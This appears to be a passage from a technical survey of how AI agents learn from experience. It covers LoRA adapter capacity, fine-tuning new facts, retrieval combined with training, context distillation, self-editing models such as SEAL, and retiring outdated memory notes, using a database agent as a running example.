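Reinforcement learning can make an agent much worse. In the table, PPO cut the reward on familiar ALFWorld variations from 60.0 to 22.1, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable training and to a reward that shows only success or failure. More recent reinforcement learning results, including RetroAgent's, are better.

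### How much an adapter can hold

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using Llama-2-7B, now an old model. When they trained it on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on a set of short programming problems. LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes over the data, and matched full fine-tuning only at rank 256. The gap was smaller in mathematics, where rank 64 reached 62.4% and full fine-tuning 64.2%.

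LoRA fell further behind when the researchers trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code. Even at rank 256, it scored 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weights had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than engineers normally give an adapter. So the guess that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes held for easier tasks but not for these.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a wider range of tests with newer models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the adapter covered all layers of the model and had enough capacity for the training data. Adapters that were too small kept pace at first and then fell behind, and those with smaller ranks fell behind sooner.

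Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by adapting the MLP layers, which process each position separately and contain most of the model's weights. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. LoRA also needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, and its results worsened more than those of full fine-tuning when many examples were processed at once.

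Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which gave each sequence 704 bits of information that the model couldn't have known or guessed. If the trained model needed only 200 bits to encode a sequence, the adapter must have stored the other 504.

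On a tiny model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, with rank 16 reaching 3.4, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. MLP adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 MB, but this is extrapolated from models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

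Given that estimate, limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain the older programming result. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains about one bit per token, so 73 million tokens contain at most about 73 million bits. A rank-16 adapter could just about hold that, and a rank-64 adapter has four times the space, but both fell well short of full fine-tuning. The way LoRA trains may also matter.

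Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found one possible reason. Adapters, especially high-rank ones, often spread their changes over far fewer patterns than their rank allows. Adding a loss term that encourages them to use more patterns improved predictions of Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or higher. Raising the rank may therefore add less usable space than expected.

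Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt provides about one bit of information, since the only feedback is a reward. Its test used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which by that estimate provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the same model has 3 million trained numbers, and it matched full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods score equally, they leave weight matrices with very different structures.

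The database agent has only a few dozen lessons, so it has more than enough space for them. At one bit per token, 80 million bits would hold over a million lessons of 60 tokens each. It is harder to get the lessons into the weights in a form the model can use.

### Why facts are harder to add

Early tests found fine-tuning a weak way to teach facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the models' original training. They either trained each model on the relevant Wikipedia passages or let it retrieve them. In one version of the training data, they added ten paraphrases of each passage, written by GPT-4. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

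| Model | Original model | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Training on the passages alone added at most 5.5 points, and it made Llama 2 worse. Paraphrases helped all three models, but retrieval still did far better. A model that has seen a fact in only one wording may learn to continue that sentence without learning to answer questions about it. For the lesson about cents, useful variations might include "divide `prc` by 100 to get dollars" and "a `prc` of 1999 means $19.99".

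In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two groups. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than examples it already knew. Its wrong answers to other questions also increased linearly with the number of new facts it learned.

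When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on a separate test was 37.5% if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned all the facts. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, as does removing unknown facts from the data. But an agent's experience is valuable mainly because it contains things the model didn't know, so either remedy would keep the model from learning much of what the training was meant to teach.

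Newer work has found a way to keep the new facts with much less damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary training taught the model about 95% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. They then tried self-distillation, in which the model first trains briefly on known facts and a frozen copy becomes its teacher. Training continues on all the facts with the loss

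$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term penalises the model when its token probabilities are very different from the teacher's. With this term, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. LoRA alone brought little improvement over ordinary training at any of the ranks tested.

The main cause seems to be that the new names resemble old ones. When the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it became more likely to place real cities there. A million invented facts with city-like names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while a million that used random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. By that logic, teaching the database agent a name like `g2_reviews` may do little harm, but teaching it hundreds of product names could do more harm.

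The 95% is also less impressive than it looks beside the results for current events, because Kaplan and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they had used in training, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained on passages and tested with separate questions. Recalling a trained answer is easier than using a fact in a new situation, which is what the database agent needs to do. More varied wording should help with this, but somebody has to produce it. To reduce that work, *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) proposes adding learned noise inside the model's layers so that each training pass works like a new wording. It reports that this helps models absorb new knowledge.

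An adapter also stores more of a detail when the training data repeats it. Tan and colleagues hid random codes in the training data of a small model. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number, the adapter stored 4.5 after three exposures and 18.9 after twelve. Because an adapter can store such details, a company that trains one on customer records should guard the adapter as carefully as the records.

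### What reward can and cannot teach

Tan and colleagues also trained the same kind of adapter with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each question. The adapter trained by imitation stored 92% of the information in hidden two-digit codes, while the one trained with GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses during training were right. The model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, so it never received a reward for one.

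Similarly, a model that doesn't know the name `g2_reviews` will hardly ever guess it, so reinforcement learning can't easily teach the agent to write it from memory. But the agent sometimes looks at a few rows before calculating, which helps it avoid mistakes with units. Because it already does this sometimes, reward can make the habit more common.

Reinforcement learning suits skills the model can already perform some of the time, while imitation can also add facts and skills the model would never discover on its own. The choice of which layers to train can also separate skills from facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the unknown facts. When they trained only the MLP layers, it learned 94%.

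Many useful lessons combine facts with skills. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models to plan with a set of tools without reading descriptions of them. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a base model stored in compressed form. The trained models planned better without the descriptions than the original models did with them. For Gemma 4 E4B, quality rose up to rank 32 and fell slightly at rank 64. Both of the models tested lost some general knowledge in training. The planning result is encouraging for the database agent, because knowing which table holds which reviews is much like knowing which tool does what. However, the training data would have to stay accurate, and some of it would be wrong after question 20.

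### When training is practical

Training with LoRA requires access to the model's weights or a supplier that offers fine-tuning as a service, so it can't be used on models offered only for inference.

Training also needs far more examples than the 40 questions in the database task. Song and colleagues used between 1,483 and 3,321 expert trajectories for each environment, and the mathematics test at Thinking Machines Lab used about 320,000 attempts. By contrast, a note from question 3 can help the agent with question 4. A company could generate more practice questions from the same database, but it would need a reliable way to check the answers.

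LoRA reduces the computation in each training step. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token, while LoRA with rank $r$ takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$. When $N$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. It also reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The overall saving in computation can be smaller if LoRA needs more steps. In one test with a small model, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found that a rank-8 adapter took 56% more steps than full fine-tuning to reach the same stage and saved only 5% of the computation. A rank-64 adapter took 13% more steps and saved 15%. Engineers also need to plan for testing each new adapter, partly because fine-tuning can change a model's safety behaviour.

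An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. The numbers in $B$ and $A$ correct that model's $W$, and a new model has different weights and often matrices of a different size. When a company replaces its base model, it can reuse its text notes immediately, but it has to train a new adapter. It should therefore keep the trajectories, because successful attempts can serve as examples for the new model too. Preference pairs are less reusable because they target mistakes that the old model made, and reinforcement learning needs new attempts from the new model.

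## Combining retrieval with fine-tuning

A company can use both a store of past attempts and a LoRA adapter. It can train a model to make better use of what it retrieves. It can also train the contents of its notes into the weights, so the agent no longer has to look them up.

### One study, three methods

To study how retrieval and LoRA work together, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested each alone and both together on the same tasks. The adapter that completed 94.1% of household chores in ALFWorld came from this study. They call retrieving whole past attempts ExpRAG, short for experience retrieval-augmented generation.

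The researchers used ALFWorld's household chores and ScienceWorld's school experiments. The standard test tasks are very similar to the practice ones, so they split the tasks by type instead. In ALFWorld, the familiar types were placing an object, cleaning an object and examining one under a lamp. The unfamiliar types were heating an object, cooling an object and placing two objects. In ScienceWorld, the agent might practise boiling and melting, then face a test on genetics or mixing paint. ALFWorld had 61 unfamiliar test tasks and ScienceWorld had 64, so each task is worth about 1.6 points.

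The main experiments used four small open models: Ministral 3-8B, Gemma 3-4B and two versions of Qwen 2.5-7B, one of them adapted for long inputs. The store contained both successful and failed attempts by a program with hand-written rules. The harness pasted the complete logs of the closest matches into the prompt, listing successes and failures separately.

### Retrieval with a frozen model

Without retrieval, Ministral completed 4.48% of ALFWorld tasks and 10.40% of ScienceWorld tasks. With the best retrieval settings, it completed 64.18% and 35.24%. Some of this gain probably came from showing the model how to write valid commands, because even retrieved attempts at the wrong types of task helped a little.

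The number of attempts retrieved, K, mattered more in ALFWorld than in ScienceWorld. With one, two and four attempts in the prompt, the success rate was 39.3%, 51.0% and 64.2% in ALFWorld, and 26.6%, 34.7% and 33.6% in ScienceWorld. In one timing test, a single retrieved attempt lengthened the average prompt from about 490 tokens to 1,850, while the average number of steps fell from 48 to 34. The researchers chose two attempts for their later experiments.

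The contents of the store mattered even more, because a log about cleaning a plate gives little help to an agent that has to heat an apple. With four attempts in the prompt, Ministral completed 65.0% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks when the store covered every task type, and 7.1% when it covered only the familiar types.

Searching again at every step, which seemed promising for the database agent, had mixed results. It lowered success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 65.0% to 55.7% with the full store and four attempts, but raised it from 62.8% to 65.6% with a store of only the relevant types. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues suggest that replacing the examples at each step leaves the agent's earlier actions in the prompt without the examples that explain them.

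The format of the examples can matter as much as their content. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks when its four example attempts were in JSON, but 1.5% when they were in plain text. Ministral was much less sensitive to the format. A team that gets poor results from retrieval should probably try another format before giving up on it.

### Training with the examples present

The researchers then trained LoRA adapters on successful attempts at the familiar types only. In the ordinary version, the model saw just the task and the log. In the version they call ExpRAG-LoRA, each training prompt also contained two retrieved attempts at similar tasks, so the model could learn to use them. These are Ministral's success rates, in per cent:

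| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| LoRA only | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| LoRA, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| LoRA trained with retrieved examples | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

LoRA alone was almost perfect on familiar chores, but it did worse than the frozen model with retrieval on unfamiliar ones. Adding retrieval after training nearly doubled the LoRA model's success rate on unfamiliar types of chores, from 34.4% to 67.2%. Including the retrieved examples during training raised it to 88.5%, and the model completed only one fewer of the 73 familiar chores.

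A likely explanation is that a model trained without examples learns routines for particular chores, whereas one trained with examples can also reduce its loss by copying useful steps from them. The second model therefore practices reading and adapting old attempts, which still helps with new chores. For the database agent, the equivalent would be to train it on many databases with their notes in the prompt, then give it notes about one it had not seen.

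The other models followed the same pattern in ALFWorld. On unfamiliar task types, training with examples raised Gemma's success rate from 1.6% with LoRA alone to 73.8%, Qwen 2.5-7B's from 21.3% to 90.2%, and the long-input Qwen's from 23.0% to 91.8%. Both Qwen models also improved on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, reaching 29.7%. Gemma completed only four of the 64 unfamiliar science tasks, the same number as with LoRA alone, although its success rate on the familiar ones rose from 8.2% to 31.8%. Gemma was the smallest of the four models and gained almost nothing from retrieval on these tasks when frozen, so it may not have been able to follow the examples.

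The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA. The adapters' training data included no attempts at the unfamiliar types, while the ALFWorld store held 1,805. An engineer could have trained the adapters on those attempts too, and the 94.1% result shows that LoRA works well when the training data covers every type. Retrieval is more useful when there are too few examples to train on. In a later run, with just five stored attempts for each unfamiliar type, the retrieval-trained Ministral still completed 83.6% of the tasks.

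Deciding when to stop training was harder than usual because agents using Llama 3.1-8B often kept improving after their loss on held-out attempts had started to rise. Engineers normally take a rising held-out loss as a sign of overfitting. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues recommend testing the agent on real tasks at several points during training instead of relying on the loss.

### When the stored attempts are poor

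A store full of expert attempts is a generous assumption, so the researchers took the Ministral adapter trained with examples and changed only what was in the store. These are its success rates on unfamiliar types, averaged over three runs:

| Contents of the store | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts at the unfamiliar types | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Five expert attempts per type | 83.6 | 54.7 |
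| Attempts by a larger model, Qwen 2.5-70B | 90.2 | 38.0 |
| Expert attempts at familiar types only | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Nothing | 30.6 | 3.1 |
| The agent's own first tries | 60.7 | 4.7 |
| Own first tries and expert attempts | 93.4 | 29.7 |

Training a model with retrieved examples can make it dependent on them. With an empty store, the adapter trained with retrieval completed 3.1% of the science tasks, compared with 14.6% for the adapter trained without it. In ALFWorld, the two performed about equally well.

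The last two rows come from a test of learning from failure. The agent tried each task once without retrieval, the harness stored the log whether or not it had succeeded, and the agent tried again with no change to its weights. In ALFWorld all 61 first tries failed, but having them in the store doubled the adapter's success from 30.6% to 60.7%. (The first tries seem to have come from the model before fine-tuning, since the adapter alone would have succeeded at some of them.)

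The same failed attempts did not help the frozen model, which stayed at 0%, or the adapter trained without retrieval, which stayed at 31.1%. The ability to use them must therefore have come from training with examples in the prompt. It is less clear how the failures helped the agent. The log of a failed kitchen search still records where the apple is, so the agent may have used it partly to find objects and only partly to avoid repeating mistakes.

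In ScienceWorld, the first tries barely helped on their own, and mixing them with expert attempts lowered success from 47.9% to 29.7%. Only two of the 64 tries had succeeded, and 29 had earned the lowest possible score. The search compares task descriptions, so a failed try at the same task should rank first and take one of the two places in the prompt. A harness could avoid this by reserving a place for a successful attempt.

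The method still needs to be given good attempts at each new type of task. When the store held only familiar types, success fell by more than half in ALFWorld and by four fifths in ScienceWorld. A stronger model can supply some of these attempts, as the Qwen 2.5-70B row shows, but only if it can solve the tasks. After the database migration, the agent would have many old examples and no new ones. The experiments also reused only one previous try, so they don't show what happens as an agent's own attempts accumulate over months.

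### Learning to use notes that change

Retraining a model every time its notes change would remove much of the benefit of having notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that such frequent retraining may be unnecessary. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram sells an agent service and trains models on its customers' information, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

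Engram gave open models a fixed set of notes written by another agent, then trained LoRA adapters with reinforcement learning. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost, so the model could learn which notes to read and when to check the original files. The tests covered a simulated law firm, a simulated office-supplies business with inconsistent data, and Engram's internal documents. Training improved accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with the same models using the same notes without training.

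A model trained on the first version of its notes still did better than an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. Engram concludes that the model had learned general ways of using notes instead of memorising their contents. This agrees with the ALFWorld results, in which a model trained with examples could use new ones for unfamiliar chores. Engram says training costs 5% to 30% as much as building the notes, but these are a vendor's figures from tests it chose.

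### Moving notes into the weights

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if a note were in its prompt when it isn't. This would save compute if an agent needs the same note for nearly every task. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a common method in which the model performs tasks with written instructions in its prompt, and engineers then fine-tune the same model on those attempts with the instructions removed.

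A more precise version matches probabilities as well as words. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the notes $n$ and the question $x$. The student reads only the question, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid n, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical.

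Suppose the notes include the lesson about cents, and the model has to choose between dividing the average of `prc` by 100 and leaving it alone. The teacher gives these choices probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The student, with no notes, starts at 0.2 and 0.8, so the divergence is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.2} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.8} \approx 1.34$$

If training moves the student to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The student now usually divides by 100 without a note. This training doesn't require the correct answer, but if the note was wrong, the student learns the mistake just as thoroughly.

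The student also needs to train on situations it will encounter. If it trains only on the teacher's attempts, it gets no examples of what to do after one of its own mistakes. *Experience Funnel* (2026) describes a method called on-policy context distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher, with the notes in its context, provides the target probabilities at each step. It reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which heavily penalizes choices to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one.

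Distillation seems to transfer some habits better than others. *Harness-Zero* (2026) looked for behaviours that a model showed only when its harness supplied extra help such as notes, skills and tools, then checked whether those behaviours remained after distillation. On spreadsheet tasks, the trained model inspected the file before editing it in all 32 relevant cases, but ran its final script in only 52 of 75. These figures measure whether the model kept each habit, not whether its answers were correct.

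Developers also have to choose which notes to move into the weights. *SkillCore* (2026) trains reusable procedures into the weights and leaves task-specific skills where the agent can still read them. For the database agent, "check the unit of a price column" would go into the weights, while "`prc` is in whole cents" would stay in a file.

### Self-Consolidation: compressing past attempts

*Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines text notes with a form of distillation. Its system, EvoSC, compares successful and failed attempts, writes down common errors and useful patterns, and keeps these notes in a queue that drops the oldest entries. It also periodically compresses past attempts into trained parameters.

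EvoSC stores these numbers in a learnable prompt instead of a LoRA adapter. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. EvoSC adds 20 more lists, which don't correspond to any words, at the start of the input. Training adjusts these lists while the model's own weights stay fixed. For Llama 3.1-8B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, the 20 lists contain 81,920 numbers, fewer than a rank-16 adapter for one matrix of the size described earlier.

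In the largest setting, the teacher read 20 past attempts, while the student read eight of them and the learnable prompt. Training made the student more likely to choose the teacher's actions, so the prompt had to make up for the 12 attempts the student didn't read. The agent then worked with the trained prompt and another 20 attempts as text, for a total of 32 including those 12.

Yu and colleagues tested EvoSC on LifelongAgentBench, which has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 knowledge-graph query tasks. EvoSC had a higher average success rate than four other memory systems with both models they tried. Its lead over the best of the others ranged from 0.7 points, for Qwen 2.5-7B on databases, to 10.6 points, for the same model on knowledge graphs. The 10.6-point comparison is a little uneven because the other systems ran out of memory in the setting where EvoSC did best.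 Over the settings that every system completed, that lead was about 8.3 points.

The distillation step contributed little to these averages. These are the average success rates with and without it, in per cent:

| Model and tasks | Text notes only | Text notes and learnable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, databases | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, operating systems | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, databases | 75.4 | 75.7 |
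| Qwen 2.5-7B, operating systems | 54.4 | 55.6 |

The learnable prompt's main benefit was saving space. Qwen ran out of memory with 32 attempts as text alone, but could use 32 once the learnable prompt had replaced some of them. More experience didn't always help, as Qwen's success rate on operating-system tasks was 59.4% with 16 attempts and 56.4% with 32. The best evidence for compression comes from the knowledge-graph tasks, which have longer logs. EvoSC got its highest scores there with 16 attempts, 42.7% for Llama and 45.2% for Qwen, and none of the other systems could fit that many.

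### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Someone has to write the varied wordings that help a model learn facts from fine-tuning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do this for itself. Their method, SEAL, works as follows when the goal is to learn a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications. The researchers call this a self-edit.
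2. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this for several different lists, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it.

SEAL scores a self-edit only by how well the model answers questions after training on it, whereas context distillation trains the model to match a teacher.

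The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. They trained the model either on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly without the passage, in per cent:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
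| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, as in the earlier tests with Wikipedia. After only two rounds of practice on 50 passages, SEAL wrote lists that worked as well as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the original model could understand when it had them in the prompt, but the adapted model still got more than half the questions wrong. For facts like these, retrieving the passage would be simpler.

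The researchers also applied SEAL to visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Here the self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and set up the training. A model with one billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from the examples alone. With self-edits, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before SEAL training and 72.5% after. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

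The form of the self-edit makes a large difference, and the model isn't yet good at choosing it. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B write its own instructions for producing training text. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for a human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. The model's instructions also quickly became very similar to one another.

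SEAL takes a lot of computation because every self-edit has to be tested by training a copy of the model. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds. With 50 passages and five self-edits for each, one round needs 250 tests, or two to three hours if they run one after another. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions while the passage is still in its context, but if the model got the answers wrong, training would reward self-edits that teach those wrong answers.

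The most serious problem for an agent that keeps learning is that new self-edits damage old ones. The researchers updated the model on a series of passages, one at a time, and after each update retested it on all the earlier passages. Its scores on those passages gradually fell, though they didn't collapse completely. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this. Other methods may have similar trouble, since *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) cites evidence that repeatedly training experience into the weights can end in collapse.

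An agent that learned about cents at question 3 could therefore have lost part of that lesson by question 20, and no file would show that anything was missing. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the notes after training and periodically building a new adapter from all of them at once. In the SQuAD test, SEAL scored only about three points lower when trained on 200 passages together than when trained on each passage separately.

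## Correcting, updating and deleting what was learned

After question 20, the rule "`prc` is the Electronics price, in cents" is only partly true, because current prices are in `prc_v2`. If the agent gets question 24 wrong, lists the table's columns again and finds `prc_v2`, it has to correct the rule everywhere it is stored.

### One rule in three stores

In a text store, the agent can search for `prc` and split the note in two: "`prc` is in whole cents" and "current Electronics prices are in `prc_v2`, as of question 24". This takes seconds, but it fixes only the copies that the search finds. The rule may remain in the `electronics_dollars` program, or in a note about Electronics prices being in cents that doesn't name the column. A missed copy can turn up at question 30 and contradict the corrected note.

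A knowledge graph already stores the rule as two relations: "Electronics has its price in `prc`" and "`prc` is in whole cents". The harness gives the first an end date, as Zep does, and adds a relation from Electronics to `prc_v2`. It leaves the second unchanged. Every later search that starts from Electronics then finds the new column.

Because an adapter has no separate entries to edit, engineers can train it further on new examples, build a new one from corrected examples, or remove it. Further training may damage other lessons, and a new adapter needs enough correct answers from the changed database. Removal takes effect immediately but also discards lessons that still hold. Until the adapter is corrected or removed, the harness could add a note about `prc_v2` to the prompt, but the note would have to override behavior learned in training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*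 lists the lack of a reliable way to undo errors as one of the main drawbacks of continual fine-tuning.

### How an outdated note does harm

An agent with no notes would have to look at the columns before answering, and would probably see `prc_v2`. An agent with the old note skips that query and loses its best chance of noticing the change. The search keeps returning the note because it still matches questions about Electronics prices as closely as before.

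The same thing happens in office work. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent that reported a vendor's approval as still pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. In their simulation, an agent chose a tool for each task and then learned whether the choice had worked. At some point the researchers reversed which tool was correct without telling the agent. They ran the simulation 50 times with 160 tasks each, then repeated it with real programs reading real files. These are the success rates while the reversal was in force, in per cent:

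| Method | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Append-only (keep every entry) | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Last-write-wins (replace an entry after a new success) | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| TEPA | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Append-only memory worked well before the reversal, while its entries were still true, but afterwards it did about a third worse than no memory. Last-write-wins did no better because it replaced an entry only after the agent succeeded with a different tool, which rarely happens when the agent keeps following the old entry.

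The researchers also give a condition for when this happens. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ the chance that it then follows the entry, and $b$ the benefit of its entries that are still true. Append-only memory does worse than no memory when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

If the old price note is retrieved for 80% of questions about Electronics prices and the agent follows it 90% of the time, it causes wrong answers to 72% of them. Other notes are unlikely to make up for that on price questions. On other questions, the agent's lessons could still help more than they hurt, because most of them remain correct after the migration.

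### How TEPA retires a fact

TEPA stores each fact as a key, which identifies the subject, and a value, which is the claim. For the database agent, a key could be "column with the current Electronics price" and its value `prc`. Two entries conflict if they have the same key and different values. TEPA counts the observations that support an entry, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates the chance that it still holds:

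$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be far too slow to retire a well-established rule. If eight answers have confirmed `prc`, $q$ is 0.9, and it would take 21 contradictions to bring it below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once the entry has at least three outcomes. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, two contradictions are enough.

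A retired entry goes into an archive, where people can inspect it but ordinary searches can't find it. The new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations, and the agent can use it once its own $q$ reaches 0.6. One observation can count both against `prc` and for `prc_v2`, so the change could take as few as three questions. Most of TEPA's errors came from this short delay. Switching off only retirement reduced success to 21.1%.

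The method also did better than clearing the whole memory, because it removed only the entry that had become false. But the experiment made this easier than it would be in practice. The researchers defined the keys in advance, whereas a harness working with the database might file the two columns under separate keys, `prc` and `prc_v2`, and would then never detect a conflict. The experiment also used a fixed program as the agent, so no language model could misread an entry.

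Zhou and colleagues got mixed results on other tasks. When users' preferences reversed, append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, no memory 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tests each new entry on a few tasks before using it 87.2%. But over that whole test, this version did no better than an agent with no memory. On a public benchmark that states each new fact directly, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%, so replacing the old fact was enough. TEPA scored 4.0% on questions that required several linked facts, and zero on a very long version of the benchmark.

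### Reviewing notes between sessions

TEPA corrects entries as results arrive. An agent can also correct its notes offline, in dreaming sessions like those that built Anthropic's wiki. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes scheduled dreaming that looks for patterns across past sessions. According to Bronsdon, OpenAI released a similar feature in 2026.

For the database agent, a review might go like this:

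1. Reread the logs of recent questions.
2. Compare each note with the queries and results behind it.
3. Correct or remove notes that the logs contradict, such as the old price rule after question 24.
4. Merge duplicates, link related notes and move the most useful ones to where the agent will see them first.

Maintaining notes offline keeps the work from interrupting the agent's task. In Anthropic's Pokémon Red experiments, an older model tried to maintain its notes while playing. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, describes 17 steps in which the model created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

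The same experiments include a good example of a correction. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon through a cave that runs from west to east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building west of the mountain, as a landmark, but had noted that it was to the east. So when Claude left the building, it recorded Mt. Moon as finished, walked on and fell off the ledge.

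The fall should have revealed the mistake, but Claude's navigation tool didn't show the ledge, so Claude decided it had walked too far west and kept the note. It fell twice more, then gave up and had to be prompted to continue. It went back to an earlier city to heal and never reached Cerulean City.

Anthropic then had Claude review the folder containing the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the session logs and corrected the location. With the new note, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and later reached Cerulean City. This is only one comparison, and chance affects any run of the game. Still, it shows how a false note can survive contrary evidence, since the agent used the note to interpret its fall. A reviewer reading the whole log has less reason to rely on the note.

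The harm a mistaken note can do also depends on where it is stored. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file at the start of every session, so a mistake there is loaded for every task. 机器之心 also mentions a warning in Claude Code's documentation that the model follows long instruction files less reliably. A review can keep the loaded part short by moving details into other files and linking to them.

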